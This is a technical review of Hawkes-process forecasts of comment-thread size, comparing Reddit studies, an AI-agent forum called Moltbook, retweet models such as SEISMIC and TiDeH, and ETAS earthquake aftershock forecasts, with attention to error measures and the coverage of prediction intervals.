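Krohn and Weninger (2019), in *Modelling Online Comment Threads from their Start*, tried to forecast threads before anyone had commented. They found that the usual Hawkes fit needed at least ten comments, and more than 83% of their test threads never got that many. That share ranged from 55.6% on r/changemyview, a debating forum, to 97.3% on r/sports.

Their method borrows parameters from similar posts:

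1. Fit the six Hawkes parameters to each of up to 10,000 finished threads from the same forum.
2. Link posts that have the same author or share words in their titles, with stronger links for titles that overlap more.
3. Give the new post a standard set of starting parameters, then adjust them toward those of the posts it is linked to, directly or through other posts.
4. Simulate the thread with the adjusted parameters.

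The starting parameters include one expected direct reply and a branching number of 0.05, which give an expected total of 1/(1 − 0.05), or about 1.05 comments. A post with no informative links therefore gets a very small forecast, which is right for most posts.

Once comments arrive, the method refits the model, starting from the borrowed parameters. The optimizer takes at most one step per comment, so the parameters can move much less for a thread with five comments than for one with 100. This limit acts roughly like a prior, although it does not produce a posterior distribution.

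Krohn and Weninger tested the method on nine forums, using posts made after November 30, 2017. They compared it with the usual Hawkes fit and three baselines: a randomly chosen past thread, a simulation using the parameters of a random past thread, and a simulation using the average parameters of all past threads. Their method had the lowest relative error in thread size at hour zero, and its forecasts improved considerably after the first hour. Early comments help a lot in predicting a thread's final size. On r/worldnews, threads with at least five comments in the first half hour ended with an average of 91 comments, compared with five for other threads.

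However, the error measure favours small forecasts. For each test thread, the researchers simulated five complete threads, divided each run's error by the true size and averaged the results. A forecast that is too low can have an error of at most 100%, but there is no limit for one that is too high. Suppose that 60% of threads consist of the post alone, 20% have three points and 20% have 20 points:

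| Forecast | Mean relative error | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Always the post alone | 32% | 4.2 |
| Always the mean size, 5.2 | 281% | 5.9 |
| The true distribution | 297% | 3.2 |

The true distribution has the worst relative error because its simulated runs sometimes produce 20 points for a thread that has only one. But it has the best CRPS, a score that penalizes the distance between a predictive distribution and the outcome.

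This probably explains some of the results. The new method's advantage was largest for threads with fewer than five comments, where its low starting values help most, and shrank for larger ones. Late in a thread, the simulation with average parameters sometimes beat the new method. Krohn and Weninger point out that this baseline tends to add no further comments once a thread has outgrown the typical small size.

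The comparison with the usual Hawkes fit is also uneven because that fit's average error covers a different set of threads. The researchers did not run it on threads with fewer than ten observed comments, and they removed the cases in which it failed. The study shows that a forecaster needs another source of parameters for most posts, but it gives weaker evidence that post titles and authors are a good source.

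### A test on all kinds of threads

Meagher and Friel's test avoids the main problems of the two earlier studies. It includes small threads and posts without comments, and it uses CRPS, so a model can't improve its expected score by understating thread sizes. They used 2,017 of the 38,616 discussions on r/ireland to fit the models and 3,716 to test them.

They compared five models, ranging in detail from a plain Hawkes process to one that included both the daily rhythm and uneven reply counts. They forecast each test thread's size at 48 hours after the post and evaluated the forecasts with the skill score described earlier, which compares a model's average CRPS with that of a baseline, the distribution of sizes in the training threads.

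Before any comment had appeared, none of the five models beat the baseline. After two to four hours of observation, all five had a skill above 0.5, so their average penalty was less than half the baseline's. The differences between the models were not significant.

The failure at hour zero is to be expected. When the forecaster knows nothing about a post, the distribution of past sizes is close to the best possible forecast. The only additional information the models had was the time of day, and only some of them used it. Threads average about 4 points if the post appears in the morning and about 2.5 if it appears later in the day. If half the posts fall in each group, this difference accounts for a variance of 0.75², or 0.56. With a branching number of 0.65 and the forum's average of two comments per post, the variance of all thread sizes is at least 17, so time of day explains only about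 3% of the variation.

These models did not use the title or the author, so the result does not contradict Krohn and Weninger. Their method is worth repeating on r/ireland with CRPS as the measure.

A lack of comments after the first few hours helps the forecast. About 60% of posts on r/ireland never get a comment. Suppose that direct replies take four hours on average and that posts differ enough in appeal to produce this 60%. A post that still has no comments after four hours then has about an 86% chance of never getting one. For threads that already have comments, the forecaster knows how many there are and how old they are.

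A skill above 0.5 is a good result, but the baseline becomes easier to beat as time passes because it ignores the comments already visible. If a thread has 20 comments after four hours, any forecast that starts from 20 will do better than one that still assigns a 60% chance to a final size of zero. A stricter baseline would use the final sizes of past threads that had the same number of comments at the same age. We can't tell from the reported skill whether a Hawkes model would beat that baseline.

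### Why a better fit did not improve the forecasts

The more detailed models fitted the data far better but did not forecast any better. Both can be true because fit and forecast accuracy measure different things, and because many very small improvements can add up to overwhelming evidence for a model.

Including the daily rhythm raised the natural log of the Bayes factor by 331, so the data were about 10^144 times as probable under the model with the rhythm. But if the 2,017 training threads had the forum's average of about two comments each, they contained about 4,100 comments. The gain was then 331/4,100, or about 0.08, per comment, so the rhythm made each comment only about 8% more probable on average.

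Much of that improvement concerns the exact times of comments, which do not matter for the size at 48 hours. Suppose someone comments at midnight and gets one reply. A model without the rhythm puts most of the probability on the next few hours, while a model with it puts more on the next morning. If the reply comes at 09:00, the second model fits better, but both can still forecast one reply by the end of the second day.

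The remaining differences do affect the size, but CRPS penalizes them lightly. Let G(k) be the true probability of at most k comments and F(k) the probability in the forecast. The average CRPS is then

Σ G(k)(1 − G(k)) + Σ (F(k) − G(k))²

The first sum is the penalty that even a perfect forecaster gets, because nobody can know which comments will get replies. The second sum is the penalty for using the wrong distribution. Its terms are squared, so an error of 10 percentage points at one value of k adds only 0.01.

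Two examples show how little accuracy a simpler model can lose. Both use a branching number of 0.65, close to Meagher and Friel's estimate for comments. In the first, the forecaster predicts a new post's comments and assumes that the number of direct replies is Poisson with a mean of 0.72. This gives a 49% chance of no comments, when the true figure is 60%. In the second, a thread will get 1.2 more direct replies on average, but a model that ignores the time of day predicts only 1.0.

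| Error in the model | Penalty of a perfect forecast | Extra penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 49% chance of no comments instead of 60% | 1.7 | 0.02 |
| 1.0 remaining direct replies instead of 1.2 | 2.3 | 0.02 |

Each mistake raises the average penalty by only about 1%. In the second example, the forecaster would need around 1,500 threads of this kind to detect the difference reliably. The test had 3,716 threads, but many of them had little left to forecast because most posts on r/ireland never get a comment.

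Uneven replies to comments matter even less, because at the level estimated for r/ireland they raise the standard deviation of a subtree's size by only about 5%.

The choice of model therefore depends on what is being forecast, even though the models do equally well at 48 hours. A forecast made at midnight of how many comments will arrive before 06:00 should include the daily rhythm, because the count depends on the timing. A forecast of the probability that a new post will get no comments should allow for uneven replies, because an error of 11 percentage points is large for that purpose. The plain Hawkes process is a reasonable choice for forecasting the total after two days.

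### Where the largest threads go wrong

These results describe average performance, and most threads are small. Above about 30 comments, the simulated threads in Meagher and Friel's study were smaller than the real ones.

This may be because the predicted probabilities fall too quickly as thread size increases. With a branching number of 0.65 and Poisson replies, threads with more than 60 comments should be roughly 25 times rarer than threads with more than 30. Under the power law with exponent 1.7 that Medvedev and colleagues use to describe sizes across Reddit, they would be only about three times rarer. A model that is accurate for small threads can therefore greatly underestimate the number of very large ones.

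This may be because threads differ in their branching numbers. Among threads with a branching number of 0.85, those with more than 60 comments are also only about a third as common as those with more than 30. A small share of such threads could make up most of the large ones, even if 0.65 were a good average for the forum. Or popular threads may become more visible and attract readers who would not otherwise have seen them. The size distribution alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

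The shortfall matters more for intervals than for average scores. If the model underestimates how often large threads occur, the upper limit of a 95% interval will be too low for some of the busiest threads. Moderators and websites have the most reason to want warning of those threads, so before relying on the intervals, I would check their coverage on the busiest threads separately.

### Threads written by AI agents

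The same model has now reached a very different kind of forum. Moltbook, launched in January 2026, is a discussion site on which only AI agents may post. Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, analysed 223,317 comments from its first week and compared them with comments from six technical forums on Reddit:

| | Moltbook | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that got a direct reply | 9.6% | 36.2% |
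| Median delay of the first reply | 4.55 seconds | 39 minutes |
| Half-life of the fitted exponential kernel | 0.69 minutes | 2.61 hours |
| Average depth of the deepest comment | 1.38 | 2.17 |

An agent's comment usually gets a reply almost immediately or not at all. Of the replies, 98% came within five minutes. Even the exponential kernel is too slow at short delays, because its fitted curve has a median delay of 40 seconds.

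The median thread with comments lasted about two and a half minutes, so four hours of watching would leave almost nothing to forecast. Comments drew 0.134 direct replies each on average. Ten comments that are all five minutes old would draw, on average, only about 0.03 more direct replies in total. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about direct replies to the post, which make up 87% of the comments.

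Eziz did not test forecasts of thread size, but did check the average size. Dividing the average number of direct replies to a post, 5.57, by one minus an estimated branching number of 0.154 gives 6.6 comments per thread, close to the observed 6.43. But the estimates come from the same threads, and the check would be hard to fail. Every comment is a reply either to the post or to another comment, so with the observed 0.134 replies per comment, the formula gives exactly 6.43.

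A single branching number also hides large differences between comments. Direct replies to the post drew an average of 0.153 replies each, but comments one level further down drew only 0.008. The fitted model therefore predicted that 1.1% of threads would reach a depth of three, when only 0.13% did. Reply rates also differed by topic, with comments in social forums getting replies 11% of the time and those in philosophical forums less than 2%.

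Parameters from one sample may not suit another. The archive that Eziz used is missing almost 42 hours of comments, and in the few hours recorded before the gap, only about 1% of comments got a reply. That early sample has just 30 replies, but a forecaster who relied on it would have predicted far too few replies later. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports that 6.5% of comments got a reply and that 94.6% of posts got at least one comment, compared with only 29% of posts in the archive.

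Interest in a post can fade slowly even when replies come quickly. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) finds that the rate of new comments falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the age of the post, much as it does on human platforms. This slow decline makes the final size harder to forecast. If the rate were exactly 1/t, a post would get as many comments between hours 10 and 100 as between hours 1 and 10, and the expected total would grow forever. To predict a final size, the forecaster would have to find out when the decline becomes steeper.

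Comments on Moltbook also probably don't all respond to what came before. *Form Without Function* (2026) finds that comments share only 3.2% of their vocabulary with the post they appear under, and attributes them more to the post's position in the feed than to its content. In 39.5% of threads with comments, one agent other than the post's author wrote more than half the comments. A Hawkes model treats separate replies as independent, so its prediction intervals could be much too narrow when a single agent posts ten comments in a row.

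## What do forecasts of retweets, aftershocks and other events add?

Researchers have tested self-exciting forecasts on far more retweets and earthquakes than comment threads. The retweet studies compare several models on one large data set, but they score only single-number forecasts. The earthquake studies are more useful for judging forecast intervals.

### How SEISMIC forecasts retweets

Zhao, Erdogdu and colleagues (2015), in *SEISMIC*, forecast a tweet's final number of retweets from the times of the early ones and the follower counts of the people who made them. They assume that each follower who receives a tweet passes it on with probability p(t), which they call its infectiousness. The intensity is

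λ(t) = p(t) Σ nᵢ φ(t − τᵢ)

where nᵢ is the number of followers of the i-th person to share the tweet, starting with its author. A retweet to 10,000 followers therefore raises the intensity 100 times as much as a retweet to 100. All tweets have the same kernel, which is flat for five minutes and then falls as a power law.

If infectiousness were constant, its maximum likelihood estimate would be the number of retweets divided by the number of followers reached, with each follower weighted by the share of reactions expected by now. This is the exposure estimate described earlier, with followers in place of comments. But interest in a tweet usually fades, so Zhao and colleagues use only the second half of the tweet's life so far, such as the second hour of a two-hour-old tweet, and give the latest retweets the most weight.

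The forecast has the same form as the one for a thread:

retweets so far + R/(1 − ξ)

Here R is p times the number of followers who have yet to react, and ξ is p times the average number of followers per retweeter. Suppose a tweet has 60 retweets and an infectiousness p of 0.24%. If 20,000 followers have yet to react, R is 48. With an average of 200 followers per retweeter, ξ is 0.48 and the forecast is 152 retweets. With an average of 417 or more, ξ would reach 1 and the formula would give no finite answer. In the study's test, SEISMIC could make no forecast for 1.8% of tweets after 15 minutes and 1.3% after an hour.

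The formula assumes that infectiousness stays at its current level. Zhao and colleagues allow for fading interest by multiplying R by a factor that falls from 0.80 after ten minutes to 0.56 after an hour and 0.33 after six hours. They chose these factors to minimize the median percentage error, which favours low forecasts when a few tweets grow very large. After one hour, the average uncorrected forecast almost exactly matched the average final count, so the corrected forecasts are probably too low on average.

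The test used tweets from October 2011 with at least 50 retweets, and forecasts started only when a tweet had reached 50. These were the errors, relative to the final count:

| Time since the tweet | Median error | 75th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 25% | 44% | 71% |
| 1 hour | 15% | 30% | 62% |

The study's headline error of 15% is a median, and one tweet in twenty had an error of more than 62%. These percentages are also smaller than they would be if the final count excluded the retweets already seen. But SEISMIC's median error was about 30% lower than that of a regression that multiplies the current count by the same factor for all tweets of the same age. That regression is close to the stricter baseline that the Reddit tests lacked, and SEISMIC's lower error shows that retweet times and follower counts contain useful information beyond the current total.

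SEISMIC gives no prediction interval for the final count. It doesn't specify how infectiousness will change after the forecast, so a forecaster cannot simulate the rest of the cascade without adding an assumption.

### Later models of the same tweets

In *TiDeH*, Kobayashi and Lambiotte (2016) assume that a tweet's infectiousness follows a daily cycle while fading exponentially, so the expected total number of retweets stays finite. The infectiousness curve has four parameters. In simulations, fitting all four to less than 24 hours of data from a single cascade gave unreliable estimates of the fading time and the phase of the daily cycle. When the other three parameters were known, one hour of data was enough to estimate the curve's overall level. They therefore learn the shape of the curve from other tweets and fit only its level to the new one.

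After six hours, TiDeH's error in predicting the final retweet count was about 30% lower than SEISMIC's. But the test covered only tweets that eventually got at least 2,000 retweets (738 of them), and a forecaster could not have picked these out in advance.

Chen and Tan (2018), in *Marked Self-Exciting Point Process Modelling of Information Diffusion on Twitter*, use a model in which the expected number of direct retweets depends on when a retweet appears and who makes it. For a retweet made at time τ by someone with m followers, the number is

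γ log(m + 1) e^(−βτ)

where γ and β are positive constants. The logarithm keeps a few accounts with millions of followers from dominating the forecast. The original tweet has its own expected number of direct retweets, just as a post does in the model for threads. Each event has a fixed expected number of offspring from the start, so the family-tree description still applies and the model is easy to simulate.

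They tested all three models on 94,254 tweets from the same collection. The table gives the median percentage errors:

| Time observed | Chen and Tan | SEISMIC | TiDeH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 19.1% | 22.8% | 23.7% |
| 6 hours | 11.2% | 15.1% | 12.7% |
| 12 hours | 7.3% | 10.6% | 5.9% |

TiDeH does best after 12 hours, but by then about 80% of the retweets have already appeared on average.

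SEISMIC's error after two hours in Chen and Tan's test is larger than its error after one hour in the original test, probably because Chen and Tan also forecast tweets that had not yet reached 50 retweets. A tweet with ten retweets after two hours was included only if it later reached at least 49, so the test has the same selection problem as Medvedev and colleagues' Reddit test. Chen and Tan warn that their data do not represent ordinary tweets, most of which get no retweets. They simulated up to about 100 continuations per tweet but reported only the accuracy of the means and medians, without intervals.

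These models now serve mainly as baselines. As early as 2016, *Feature Driven and Point Process Approaches for Popularity Prediction* found that a Hawkes model with constant infectiousness had a mean error at least 40% lower than SEISMIC's on one set of tweets and 33% lower on tweets about news. Most recent work uses neural networks. *Tabular Foundation Models for Multi-View Information Cascade Popularity Prediction* (2026) describes several, including one that turns a cascade into tokens for a large language model. According to *Physics-Informed Neural Network with Adaptive Clustering Learning Mechanism for Information Popularity Prediction* (2026), the newer networks improve on DeepHawkes, which combines a neural network with a Hawkes process. That comparison is of single-number forecasts, so it doesn't show which method gives the most reliable intervals.

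*Counterfactual Public Opinion Projection for Intervention Decision-Making* (2026) points out that both approaches use a cascade's history to forecast how it will develop, but cannot estimate what would happen if someone, such as a moderator, intervened.

### Earthquakes as a Hawkes process

In the ETAS model, the seismologists' version of the Hawkes process, an earthquake of magnitude m directly triggers an average of

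K × 10^(α(m − M₀))

others, where M₀ is the smallest magnitude in the catalogue. The delays follow the shifted power law described earlier. Ross (2021), in *Bayesian Estimation of the ETAS Model for Earthquake Occurrences*, writes the formula with powers of e, which only changes the scale of α.

The branching number is the average of this expression over all magnitudes. Earthquakes typically become ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude, so the average is K/(1 − α) if α is below 1. With α = 0.8 and a branching number of 0.8, K is 0.16. An earthquake of magnitude 3, the smallest in this example, directly triggers 0.16 others on average. One of magnitude 7 directly triggers about 250, or about 1,270 counting those it triggers indirectly. If α reached 1, the average would be infinite, the same kind of limit that made the New York Times retweet forecast so unstable.

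*Predictability in the ETAS Model of Interacting Triggered Seismicity* uses these values to simulate the aftermath of a magnitude 7 earthquake. A forecast that counted only the direct aftershocks of past earthquakes was far too low beyond the first half hour. The median of 500 simulated futures that also included the aftershocks of those aftershocks, and so on, was much closer to the activity in the original simulation.

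### How a public forecast gets its range

The US Geological Survey (USGS) gives the probability of at least one aftershock in a chosen magnitude range and a 95% range for the number. Its documentation describes a simpler model than ETAS, the Reasenberg–Jones model, which attributes every aftershock to the main shock. The expected rate of aftershocks of magnitude M or more at time t after a main shock of magnitude Mₘ is

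10^(a + b(Mₘ − M)) × (t + c)^(−p)

where a measures how productive the sequence is. Past sequences in similar regions vary widely in a, and the forecast includes that variation:

1. Describe the values of a from past sequences with a normal distribution.
2. For each possible a, calculate the expected number of aftershocks in the chosen period and a Poisson distribution around it.
3. Average the Poisson distributions, giving more weight to the more probable values of a.
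4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the result.

Suppose the middle value of a gives an expected 10 aftershocks. If a were known exactly, the Poisson range would be 4 to 17. If a has a standard deviation of 0.3, so that a shift of one standard deviation changes the expected number by a factor of two, the range becomes 1 to 40.

As aftershocks arrive, USGS updates the distribution of a with Bayes' rule. It usually leaves the other parameters at their regional values because fitting more than one parameter to a single sequence can be unstable. According to its documentation, the model may do poorly when large aftershocks trigger many aftershocks of their own.

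### How often the count falls inside the range

Some older tests put a Poisson range around the expected count, but that range is too narrow for a self-exciting process. In the evenly spaced thread used earlier, the expected number of further comments is 9.6. The Poisson range is 4 to 16, while the correct range is 0 to 53. Even with the right model and exact parameters, the final count would fall inside the Poisson range only 38% of the time.

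Earthquake counts show the same problem. *High Resolution Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts for California* (2009) compared daily ETAS forecasts with past aftershock sequences and found that the counts varied more than 95% Poisson limits allow, so a standard test based on those limits would have rejected the model on many days. In *Forecasting the rates of future aftershocks of all generations* (2019), the forecasts mostly disagreed with counts of earthquakes at magnitude 2.95 and above but usually agreed with counts above 4.95. The paper attributes the better agreement to the small number of large earthquakes, which made it hard for any forecast to fail.

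Better tests use the full predictive distribution. *Earthquake Forecasting with ETAS.inlabru* (2025) describes a number test that simulates many futures and calculates the share with no more events than occurred. This is the probability integral transform applied to earthquake counts.

Ross shows how much parameter uncertainty can matter. He fitted ETAS to 1,120 earthquakes in Southern California, the last of which was the large one of July 2019, and forecast how many earthquakes of magnitude 3.5 or more would occur in the rest of the year. The actual number, 338, was consistent with the forecast that averaged over the posterior distribution, but not with the narrower plug-in forecast, which treated the fitted parameters as exact. This is direct evidence that plug-in intervals can fail on real data, although it is only one outcome and the test was retrospective.

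Ebrahimian and Jalayer (2017), in *Robust seismicity forecasting based on Bayesian parameter estimation*, made retrospective daily forecasts for the two weeks after the 2016 Amatrice earthquake in Italy, averaging over uncertain ETAS parameters. On 12 of the 14 days, the earthquake count fell between the forecast's 16th and 84th percentiles, a range that should contain about 68% of outcomes. This isn't strong evidence that the ranges were too wide, because correct ranges would contain the count on at least 12 days 13% of the time if the days were independent.

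*Improved Earthquake Forecasting Model Based on Long-term Memory in Earthquake* (2020) tested a revised ETAS model on six major earthquakes, and almost all the counts fell inside its 90% intervals. Together these tests suggest that intervals from a full simulation can be about right, but none has enough independent outcomes to distinguish 85% coverage from 95%.

### Are direct aftershock counts Poisson or geometric?

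The standard ETAS model assumes that an earthquake of a given magnitude has a Poisson number of direct aftershocks. Molchan, Peresan and Varini (2025), in *Number of Aftershocks in Epidemic-Type Seismicity Models and in Reality*, argue that a geometric distribution fits real data better. In that distribution, zero is the most probable number, and the probability falls by the same factor with each additional aftershock.

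The Poisson and geometric distributions give very different intervals. For an earthquake expected to have 10 direct aftershocks, the 95% range is 4 to 17 under the Poisson distribution and 0 to 38 under the geometric one. In the superspreading model for threads, the geometric distribution corresponds to ψ = 1, the value used in the earlier examples. The estimate of ψ for comments on r/ireland is about 7, which is closer to the Poisson case.

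Molchan and colleagues extend ETAS to allow other distributions for the number of direct aftershocks. They prove that, after a very large main shock, the total number of aftershocks above a suitable magnitude has the same type of distribution as the number of direct ones. The version with a geometric distribution agreed well with the worldwide record of earthquakes above magnitude 6, without any fitted parameters. But they report this agreement only for the lower 95% of the distribution, which excludes the upper limit of a 95% interval, at the 97.5th percentile.

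The dispute matters less when a forecast already allows for differences in productivity. If the mean of a Poisson count varies from case to case according to an exponential distribution, the resulting count has a geometric distribution. The USGS method can therefore give a wide range even though it starts with Poisson counts.

### Aggressive episodes in hospital

In their comparison of kernels, Potter and colleagues also forecast how many aggressive episodes a psychiatric inpatient would have in the coming minutes. The error of their exponential Hawkes model rose from 11% for one-minute forecasts to 56% for 25-minute forecasts. This error is the difference between the forecast and the actual count, divided by the actual count, or by 1 if there were no episodes.

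With this measure, a forecast of zero has an error of 0% when nothing happens and 100% otherwise. Its average error is therefore the share of periods with at least one episode, which the study also reports:

| Forecast period | Hawkes model | Constant-rate Poisson | Always zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| 5 minutes | 28% | 84% | 26% |
| 10 minutes | 36% | 106% | 34% |
| 25 minutes | 56% | 270% | 46% |

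The Hawkes model forecasts much better than the Poisson model beyond one minute, but always forecasting zero would have done slightly better than either. Much of the increase in error over longer periods occurs because they are less likely to contain no events.

The Hawkes model is still useful for identifying periods of higher risk. If we pick one period with an episode and one without, it gives the period with the episode a higher probability about 85% of the time for one-minute periods and 78% for 25-minute periods. The Poisson model does no better than chance. Percentage error does not show this ability, and the same could happen on a forum where most threads are tiny.

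### What carries over to comment threads

Comment threads have no close equivalent to the follower counts used to forecast retweets or the magnitudes used to forecast aftershocks. Seismologists can estimate an earthquake's magnitude soon after it happens, and from that the number of aftershocks to expect, but a forecaster learns how strongly a new comment attracts replies only as they arrive. Multiplying a comment's expected replies by its author's follower count would make little sense on a forum where everyone sees the same page.

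Threads have the advantage that reply links show which comment each reply answers. The Twitter data do not show which tweet or retweet each person was responding to, and nobody can observe which earthquake triggered another.

Earthquake catalogues also cover decades, while a thread may be over in a day. A forum's thousands of finished threads can replace a long catalogue if they resemble the thread being forecast.

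Research on retweets and aftershocks also supports the earlier advice to pool data. Kobayashi and Lambiotte, for retweets, and the USGS, for aftershocks, take most of their parameters from past cases and update only one or two using the new case, because fitting more to a single short record is unreliable.

A forecaster could use the same approach for the direct replies to a post, which are hard to forecast early on. Suppose past posts on a forum drew four direct replies on average and typically received 30% of them in the first two hours. Suppose also that the posts' appeal, meaning the number of direct replies each could expect, followed an exponential distribution. A new post has drawn ten direct replies in its first two hours. Dividing ten by 0.3 gives an expected total of 33, with 23 still to come. Combining the ten replies with the record of past posts gives an estimated appeal of (1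 + 10)/(1/4 + 0.3) = 20, and 70% of that is 14 replies still to come. The second forecast is lower because a post with ten early replies is more likely to have had a lucky start than to be one of the rare posts that draw 33.
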